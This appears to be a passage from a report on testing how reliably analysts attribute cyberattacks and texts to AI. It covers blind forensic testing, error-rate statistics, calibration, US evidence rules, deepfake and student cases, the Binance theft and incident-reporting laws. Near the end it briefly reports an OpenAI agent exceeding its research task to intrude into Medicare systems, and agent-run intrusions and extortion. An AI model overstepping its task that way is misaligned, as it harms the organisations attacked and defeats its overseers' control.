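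By the end of 2018 the laboratory had submitted 973 blind cases and completed 901, all satisfactorily. It submitted about 360 more in 2025, judging by the charts in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

Analysts recognised 51 of the 901 cases as tests. Clues included handwriting on some forms that was too neat for a police officer and one set of fingerprints that was "too good". One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun smelled familiar, although she had never examined that gun. The laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for each test they spot and fines them $1 for a wrong guess. The true number may be higher, because some analysts may not have reported their suspicions.

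With no failures in 901 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%, but this combines very different tasks. The bounds for separate sections are more informative:

| Section | Completed cases | 95% upper bound with no errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxicology | 381 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 2.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 11% |
| Digital forensics | 10 | 26% |

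A case rated satisfactory could still include a mistake. In one digital forensics case, the analyst captured only part of some text messages, which led the laboratory to revise its procedure. The testers made mistakes too, such as accidentally contaminating a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs. Designers of blind tests therefore need to check that the official answers are right.

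Neuman and colleagues report 51 firearms cases completed by June 2021, with no false matches or false exclusions. But examiners answered "inconclusive" for 106 of the 143 comparisons between items from different guns. The remaining 37 conclusive answers give an upper bound of about 8% on the false positive rate. The real bound is higher because one case can include many comparisons. Two examiners also reached each answer jointly, so the study didn't measure how often one examiner working alone would be wrong.

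*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls the programme "a major breakthrough" in measuring forensic error rates. That is reasonable for toxicology, where cases accumulate quickly, but less so for firearms, where more than five years of testing produced only 51 cases.

The programme isn't especially expensive. Its supplies cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples, compared with about $28,000 for the laboratory's open tests. The main cost is labour, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a similar programme needs at least two full-time staff.

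### A blind test for AI attribution

A security company could insert test cases into its own work in much the same way. A customer that had agreed to take part could submit a prepared script or report a break-in that testers had staged on an isolated part of its network. Only the testers and a contact at the customer would know it was a test. The testers would have to keep the files out of shared malware databases and make sure nobody published a report about the fake attack.

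The test would need four kinds of case:

| Kind of case | How testers could make it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | A programmer works without AI tools while software records the session | False positives |
| AI-made | A model writes the code or runs the intrusion, and testers keep its logs | Sensitivity |
| Mixed | A model tidies a person's code, or a person relays a chatbot's commands | Whether analysts identify the right contribution |
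| Misleading | A person adds emoji and tutorial comments to their own code, or testers remove them from a model's code | Whether planted or missing signs fool analysts |

The human-made scripts should include professional code as well as malware. Old malware is cheap to obtain, but analysts may recognise its age from the software it targets, so testers would also have to commission new code. The AI-made cases should come from models available to attackers at the time of the test.

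Analysts should answer a separate question about each contribution, such as whether a model wrote most of the code and whether a model chose the commands. They should answer each question with a probability or "inconclusive", and the testers should report how often analysts answered "inconclusive" in each kind of case.

Before the test, the testers should record the correct answers and the scoring rules in a file and give the file's hash to someone outside the company, so that any later change would be detectable.

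Analysts need some context, such as the date of the attack and the software on the victim's machine, but they don't need to know that the customer suspects AI or what a colleague thinks. If analysts normally hear such things, testers can ask them for one judgment beforehand and another afterwards.

The test could also measure this bias directly, as Sunde and Dror did. The testers would tell a random half of the analysts that the customer suspects AI. If this raised the false positive rate from 10% to 20%, the testers would need about 200 judgments of human-made cases from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

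### How many cases are enough

The number of human-made cases matters most, because it limits how low a false positive rate the test can establish. If analysts flag none of them, the upper bound on the rate is:

| Human-made cases, none flagged | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An analyst who makes no mistakes on five human-made scripts could therefore still be wrong about nearly half of such scripts. The number of cases needed for an upper bound of *u* is:

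*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *u*)

For a bound of 1%, this gives 299 cases. One false positive in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the testers would need about 475 cases in total, with no more false positives.

These figures assume that the judgments are independent. If 30 analysts each judge 10 scripts, there are 300 judgments, but an analyst who makes one mistake is more likely than the others to make another. A rough correction is:

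effective number = total judgments / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of judgments per analyst, and *ρ* is the correlation between one analyst's errors. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 300 judgments count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1.9% instead of 1%. Giving every analyst the same 10 scripts would make this worse, because one confusing script could mislead many of them.

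An average can also hide one unreliable person, as in the fingerprint study where a single examiner made most of the false identifications. But testing just one analyst on 300 human-made scripts would take almost six years at one hidden case a week. Companies could reduce the cost by sharing prepared cases, but each analyst would still need time to work through them.

The test needs fewer AI-made cases than human-made ones. If analysts catch 80 out of 100 AI-made cases, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity is about 71% to 87%. Differences within that range change the likelihood ratio much less than the difference between a false positive rate of 1% and one of 3%.

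### NIST's evaluations and other tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs tests of this kind for software. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which some teams submitted AI-written summaries of news articles and others submitted detectors. The final round had 1,683 summaries, 180 of them written by people, and the detector teams did not know which those were.

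The results varied widely. One detector had an AUROC above 0.99 against more than 20 sets of AI summaries. In another pairing of detector and summaries, the AUROC was 0.008, meaning the detector nearly always gave the human summaries higher AI scores than the AI ones.

NIST's test doesn't settle how reliable AI attributions are. It measured software rather than analysts, and it left out texts that people and models wrote together. NIST's own AI summaries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. With only 180 human summaries, even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false positive rate as high as 1.7%.

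NIST's *GenAI* describes the 2026 version, which adds teams that write prompts for accurate and deliberately misleading texts. Detectors must also predict how many people will believe each text. NIST scheduled a trial run for September and October 2026 but had not set dates for the scored phases. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar test for images.

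A black-box study of digital forensic examiners comes closer to testing analysts, though it wasn't about AI attribution. According to Forensic Resources' *Results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners*, the researchers compared examiners' scores with their education, training, experience and laboratories. Only completing a certification programme was associated with better scores. The FBI–Noblis fingerprint study also found no link between longer experience and better scores.

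### Can a test represent real attacks?

No test can cover every attack, but testers can include common kinds, such as PowerShell scripts and ransomware intrusions, and report the results for each separately. Analysts could object that real attacks still vary too much for results from 300 known cases to apply to the next one. If so, an analyst's experience with past attacks wouldn't apply to it either.

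Investigators also rarely know the ground truth in real attacks. Testers know it when they stage the attacks themselves, but staged attacks may be simpler or tidier than real ones. A few real cases could help check for this. An attacker's exposed session logs show what the agent did in the campaign that Unit 42 investigated, and OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute have records of intrusions by agents they were running. Testers could give the victims' logs from such cases to analysts who hadn't heard about them. There are too few cases to measure an error rate, but if analysts did much worse on them than on the staged attacks, the staged attacks would probably be too easy.

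### What "high confidence" means

Security companies often borrow their wording from intelligence agencies, which distinguish likelihood from confidence. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. "High confidence" describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that something is only 60% likely. A reader who doesn't know this will probably take "high confidence" to mean "almost certain".

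Forensic laboratories in Europe often use a scale based on the likelihood ratio instead. In the version published by the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, a ratio between 10 and 100 is "moderate support", and one between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong support". These phrases describe the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of the conclusion. A ratio of 50 is moderate support for AI involvement whatever the base rate, but the probability that AI was involved is about 5% if the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and 98% if it is 50%.

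Both scales make wording more consistent without making it accurate. An analyst can say "very likely" every time they feel 90% sure and still be right only 70% of the time. Judgments are calibrated if claims given a probability of 90% are true about 90% of the time, and claims given 60% about 60% of the time. Scoring past judgments against known answers is the only way to check whether an analyst is calibrated.

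NIST uses the Brier score for this:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability of AI involvement, and *o* is 1 if AI was involved and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 90% in 50 cases, and AI was involved in 35 of them. The score is:

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

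The analyst has done no better than someone who always answered 50%. If the analyst had said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21.

A method can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a detector gives every human text a score of 0.98 and every AI text 0.99. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but anyone who reads the scores as probabilities will think every text is AI-made. Iyer and colleagues warn that reading detector scores this way could produce many false positives. Conversely, an analyst who says "20%" every time will be perfectly calibrated if AI was involved in one case in five, but the answers will be useless for telling the cases apart.

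If half of the cases in a test involve AI but fewer do in real work, analysts may learn to give probabilities that are too high for real work. Testers can avoid this by calculating a likelihood ratio for each phrase analysts use to state their confidence. This is the rate at which they use the phrase for AI-made items divided by the rate for human-made ones. Suppose analysts say "high confidence" for 60 of 100 AI-made scripts and 3 of 300 human-made ones. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.01 = 60, which an investigator can then combine with a suitable base rate.

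Publishing the error rate also matters because readers may otherwise assume it is tiny. Koehler cites a study in which people estimated how often forensic examiners make mistakes. The median estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA.

### Rewriting Google's claim

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group expressed "high confidence" that criminals had used a model to support both the discovery of a zero-day flaw and its "weaponization". The evidence for those two claims is different, so they need separate statements. If Google's analysts have no scored record, an accurate version would be:

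> We think a language model probably helped write the exploit, because the script contains an invented severity score and many tutorial-style notes. We have not measured how often such judgments are right. A model may also have helped find the flaw, but we can't tell from the script.

If the analysts had the test results in the example above, and models helped to write one in five comparable scripts, Google could be more specific:

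> A language model very likely (about 94%) helped write the exploit. In a blind test, our analysts expressed the same confidence about 60 of 100 scripts written with AI and 3 of 300 written without it. We assumed 20% of comparable scripts involve AI. We also think a model helped find the flaw, but we have no measured error rate for that judgment.

The 94% comes from multiplying prior odds of 0.25 by a likelihood ratio of 60, which gives posterior odds of 15. This figure is uncertain because 3 false positives in 300 cases put the upper bound on the false positive rate at about 2.6%. At that rate, the likelihood ratio would be 23 and the probability about 85%. The probability also depends on the base rate, and would be 98% with the original ratio of 60 if models helped to write half of comparable scripts.

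## What courts require and what false attribution costs

A 94% probability that a model helped write an exploit is enough for some decisions but not for others. It depends on what someone plans to do about the claim and how much harm would come from wrongly asserting AI involvement or wrongly ruling it out.

### How sure is sure enough

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, C₁ the cost of a false accusation, and C₂ the cost of a miss, which means failing to act on a true claim. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C₁. The expected cost of not acting is *p* × C₂. Acting is therefore better when:

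(1 − *p*) × C₁ < *p* × C₂

This rearranges to:

*p* > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally harmful, the threshold for making an accusation is a 50% probability that it is correct. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 90%.

Expressed as odds, the threshold is simply C₁/C₂, so Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to reach it:

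likelihood ratio needed = (C₁ / C₂) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

With a cost ratio of nine and a base rate of 5%, this is 9 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 171.

Requiring nine in ten accusations to be right is demanding. Suppose a university runs a detector on 10,000 essays, 500 of them written with AI, and the detector catches 90% of those 500. To meet the requirement, it can wrongly flag no more than about 0.53% of the 9,500 essays that students wrote themselves. At that rate, it will correctly flag 450 essays, but about 50 innocent students will still be accused.

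The threshold varies widely between decisions. The costs and base rates in this table are invented.

| Decision | C₁ : C₂ | Threshold | Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A firewall demands an extra login from a suspected AI agent | 1 : 99 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| A university punishes a student | 9 : 1 | 90% | 5% | 171 |
| A government retaliates against another state | 99 : 1 | 99% | 5% | 1,881 |

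When a firewall, which filters traffic entering a network, wrongly flags a legitimate visitor, the visitor loses a few seconds, but a miss could let in an intruder. A government that retaliates against the wrong country can't undo the retaliation. If it waits, it can usually still act later, so the harm from a miss (C₂) is often just the delay.

How confident an institution should be before acting on an attribution depends on the action rather than on the institution. A university could reasonably ask a student to show earlier drafts when it is only 30% sure that a model wrote the essay, because an innocent student loses little by complying.

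The formula also does not specify whose losses to count. A wrongly punished student bears most of C₁ and the university bears very little, so a university that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low.

Legal standards of proof set in advance how probable a claim must be. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", fits a dispute in which a mistaken ruling against either side would be equally bad. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, for conviction. Courts generally refuse to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", however.

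### Expert evidence under Rule 702

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that calls the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. The requirements for a reliable method and a reliable application closely resemble PCAST's foundational validity and validity as applied.

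The words "more likely than not" were added to the rule in December 2023. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been leaving the requirements for juries to weigh, which let unreliable testimony through.

The 50% standard applies to whether the testimony is reliable, not to whether the accusation is true. If a judge thinks a code-analysis method is 60% likely to be reliable, the expert may testify, but that doesn't make it 60% likely that AI wrote the code.

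The official note to the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 says that forensic experts should avoid claiming complete certainty if their method is subjective, and that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate. An analyst who called a script "undeniably AI-generated", as Huntress did, would have trouble on both points. The judge could still admit the testimony, because the rule doesn't require an error rate and allows experts to rely on experience.

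### A score without an expert

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but a detector score can reach a court through someone who only pasted a text into the detector and printed the result. The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It would require a party offering AI output without an expert to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

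The rule isn't in force and may never be. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided to hear from technology experts before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider effort to write rules for AI.

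The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. If an expert presented such studies, a court could also admit output from a system whose reasoning nobody can explain. This is a sensible standard for commercial text detectors, because their errors are easy to count even though their individual scores are hard to explain.

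Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would also ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side could access it. A detector tested only by its seller, or only on long essays when the disputed text is a ransom note, would do badly by these criteria.

### Alleged deepfakes

Courts first ask whether a photograph or recording is authentic. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. For a voice recording, a witness who recognises the speaker is usually enough. Relying on such witnesses made sense when voices were hard to fake, but in one of the voice-cloning experiments, the typical listener mistook a clone for the real speaker 83% of the time.

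The committee has a working draft of a tougher rule, 901(c), which it has not approved. It has two steps:

1. The party who alleges a deepfake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Merely calling it a fake isn't enough.
2. If that party succeeds, the side offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who says so will not ordinarily be enough, since a good fake could have fooled the witness too.

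Whether a detector's flag should satisfy the first step depends on how common fabrication is. The best system in *WildAIGC-Bench*, the test on circulating images, had a likelihood ratio of 38. If 1% of exhibits are fabricated, an exhibit it flags has only a 28% chance of being fabricated. If 10% of challenged exhibits are fabricated, the chance for a flagged one rises to 81%.

Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that law professor Daniel Capra, the committee's adviser, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. Most concern the file's history, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file, and gaps in the record of who handled it. At the committee's October 2026 meeting, Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said she didn't believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Detectors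 still provide useful evidence today, but the list would be usable even if her prediction is right.

The draft rule's tougher standard would apply only if the challenger produced evidence of generative AI, although a recording faked with ordinary editing software does the same damage. The committee has partly noticed this weakness, since it has asked whether the rule should cover more than generative AI. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which prosecutors indicted someone on the basis of fabricated audiovisual evidence from an informant. They later dropped the case, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material. A court mainly needs to know whether the recorded event happened, and requiring evidence of AI involvement adds a question that is often harder to answer.

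The committee is holding the draft back because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, only 15 of 931 federal judges (1.6%) reported a deepfake challenge. The survey includes only fakes that someone noticed and disputed, so it can't show how many judges and juries accepted without question. Ontario, Canada, is moving faster. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province expected to have the text of its rules in November.

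Courts can already deal with crude fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil case in California, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that two of them lacked facial expression and had a looping video feed, according to the order quoted by EDRM, an organisation for people who handle electronic evidence. The judge could compare the videos with another exhibit that appeared to show the real Haas. She grew more suspicious when Maridol Mendones, a plaintiff, said that some of the people shown in the suspect material were dead or impossible to contact.

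Mendones tried to shift the blame to Haas. eDiscovery Today (2025) quotes the judge's reply that the file's metadata named an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, while Apple's AI features need a much newer phone and iOS 18. This rules out one innocent explanation but doesn't prove fabrication on its own, because metadata can be false, as the judge acknowledged by "assuming" it was accurate. The evidence as a whole was strong, although a competent forger would have avoided most of these mistakes. In September 2025, the judge ended the plaintiffs' case as a penalty.

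### Students accused on a score

Universities have punished students on much weaker evidence. Adelphi University in New York accused Orion Newby, a first-year student, of using AI to write a history paper. The detection service Turnitin had given the paper an AI score of 100%, according to the law firm Steptoe. Newsday, citing Newby's lawsuit, reported that the university also considered the paper "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby said his learning and neurological disabilities, and the tutoring he received for them, had influenced his writing.

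Adelphi found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. A second offence could have meant expulsion, so his parents hired a lawyer. On 28 January 2026 a state judge, Randy Sue Marber, called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to expunge his record, according to Newsday.

CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found that Newby didn't use AI, which goes further than the quoted ruling. Newby had sued under a New York procedure in which the judge reviews whether an institution's decision had a rational basis, and a university can lack a rational basis for punishing even a student who did use AI. The case is good evidence that Adelphi punished him without adequate proof, but it doesn't confirm that Turnitin produced a false positive.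 The score of 100% also didn't mean that AI use was certain.

Accusations on a larger scale have followed the same pattern. In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university disputed the total but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. One nursing student waited about six months to be cleared. Her academic record was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she thought this was part of the reason she missed out on a position.

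The figure of a quarter of referrals shows that investigators need to check a flag before anyone is punished. It isn't a false positive rate, because it leaves out human-written work that nobody referred. The students in the other three-quarters aren't necessarily all guilty, since a student who can't prove their innocence may accept a penalty. Doing nothing also harms other students, because undetected cheating devalues their grades. A supervised conversation about the essay would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the detector.

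### Real evidence dismissed as fake

People can also falsely claim that genuine evidence was made with AI. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain from dismissing a real recording as a deepfake once deepfakes are widely known. A politician caught on a real recording has at least as much reason to call it fake as one framed by a forger, so the denial is weak evidence of forgery, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

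In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Claiming that the story was misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. The claim worked when people had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective when they had watched a video of it. Convincing fake video was rarer when the experiments were run, so video may now offer less protection against such denials.

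In two experiments published in 2022, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning didn't help people tell real videos from fake ones, but made them more likely to call a video fake, even when it was real. This fits Müller and Choong's finding that listeners have become more suspicious of real recordings.

In court, the other side can challenge a baseless denial that a recording is genuine. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash declined to confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said.

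Furman cites two other cases in which courts rejected general doubts about whether evidence was real. One federal court overturned a judgment because the defendant's lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Another court upheld a ruling that stopped a defendant from demonstrating how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. Both courts in effect required evidence about the particular item, as does the first step of draft Rule 901(c), but no judge applies that requirement to the denials voters hear.

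### How much AI mattered in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. People began drawing conclusions about AI before the company had explained what happened. On 30 October, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* that commentator Eric Schiffer saw the theft as a sign of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking".

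Binance published its account on 3 November. In June an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallet software. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and sent him an "assignment" containing malicious code. In October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools as a step toward reaching more engineers' computers, and then drained the funds.

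This account supports several explanations. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees' habit of having AI write their code. The headline goes too far, because although the June employee was trying to install an AI tool, the infection came from an advertisement and a fake installer, which could have caught someone looking for any popular program. Landymore also suggests that "perhaps" AI had fabricated the personal photos on the fake recruiter's social media account, but acknowledges that Binance's report doesn't make this clear.

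Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gave nearly the opposite account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that the victim's AI was the new element. The fake recruiter, malicious file, reused passwords and excessive permissions were all familiar methods, he said, and "none of it required a model."

Segal is right that the methods didn't require AI, but the attackers could still have used a model to write the recruiter's messages or the malicious assignment, and the methods would look the same. His statement is therefore very weak evidence that they didn't use AI. He also has a commercial interest, since Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, although he mostly advised running strangers' code on a disposable virtual machine.

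The attackers used an AI tool during the theft, so AI was involved, but this doesn't show that they brought their own AI, that a model planned anything, or how much the tool contributed. The tool may have mattered only because it had permission to reach other computers, in which case an ordinary administrative program with the same permission would have worked equally well. It contributed much more if its model found a route that the attackers had missed.

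24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treated a general remark about hacking as a claim about a specific breach. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told Yahoo Finance that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now". The article described him as blaming AI for the breach, then predicted that regulators would use the "attribution" to argue for stricter oversight and that security budgets would rise.

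### What governments and companies could get wrong

Money spent addressing the wrong cause of an attack can't be spent on the right one. After the theft, Binance said it was increasing its investment in AI-enabled detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. If Segal's account is correct, Binance could probably gain more for less money by restricting what its internal tools can reach and isolating outside code, though the detection software may still be sensible because it can also catch ordinary intrusions. Segal also recommends promising not to punish employees who report that they ran something dangerous while looking for another job. None of his recommendations depends on whether the attacker used AI.

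Legislators can make the same mistake on a larger scale. They could have cited the withdrawn paper that attributed 80% of ransomware to AI-enabled groups to justify a law aimed at AI models, when stolen passwords and unpatched devices were the larger problem.

False or exaggerated claims can also move blame from people to software. Reports that an AI agent committed extortion can obscure the person who chose the victim, as Walton argued about JADEPUFFER. A company may also find it convenient to say that its AI acted alone. The US Justice Department has begun to address this in a memorandum of 3 December 2026, which directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records can be used to reliably reconstruct what people instructed and what the AI then did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memorandum also calls for companies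 to justify "zero data retention", where the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. It creates no new legal duty to keep records, but a company that has none will find it harder to show whether a person or a model was responsible.

False attribution does the most harm when it leads to retaliation. Evidence that an agent ran an attack doesn't identify who started it, and the agent's use of a Chinese model doesn't implicate China, because anyone can download one.

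Missing AI involvement could lead to the same error. The Medicare intrusion was the work of an OpenAI agent that had gone beyond a research task, but Australian investigators could have mistaken it for foreign espionage if they had discovered it themselves. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion late, which delayed the warning.

Failing to detect AI involvement can also hide what models can do. If analysts attribute an agent's intrusion to a skilled person, the developer won't learn that its safeguards failed, and other defenders won't prepare for attacks at an agent's speed. Safety testers may keep assuming the model can't do such things outside a laboratory. These harms justify sharing uncertain findings early, with the uncertainty stated. A private warning that an attack "may involve an AI agent" does little damage if wrong, and can be useful at a probability of 20%. A public accusation against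 a company or a country requires a much higher probability.

### When companies must report an incident

Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly require a report well before anyone could prove the case in court. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

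A voluntary code for these models, separate from the one on marking AI content, gives a company two days to make an initial report about disrupted infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The company must report if it has established, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that the model caused the harm. The Act has a similar test for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, although the EU has postponed most of its rules for them. A provider must report once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

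Neither text gives a percentage for "reasonable likelihood". It presumably means less than "more likely than not", and a low threshold is appropriate because a mistaken report mostly just wastes some of a regulator's time.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't specify how much proof counts as discovering an incident, so a company that searches its records carelessly may have less to report.

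SB 53 also defines these incidents narrowly. They include death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare breach injured nobody and would probably not have qualified.

The exact claim about AI's role in the Binance theft can determine whether a model developer has to report it under SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in lost property, and the theft was six times that size. But a cyberattack or theft counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The developer would have had 15 days to report the theft if a frontier model had run the whole operation by itself, but would have nothing to report under that provision if people directed the theft and used Binance's AI tool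 for one step.

Both laws put the duty on the AI developer, which may not know about an attack. If a security company infers from a victim's logs that an agent was responsible, neither law requires it to tell the developer or the regulator. When operators of essential services are hit by a significant incident, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires them to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it. They must say whether they suspect a malicious act, but they don't have to say whether they suspect AI was involved.
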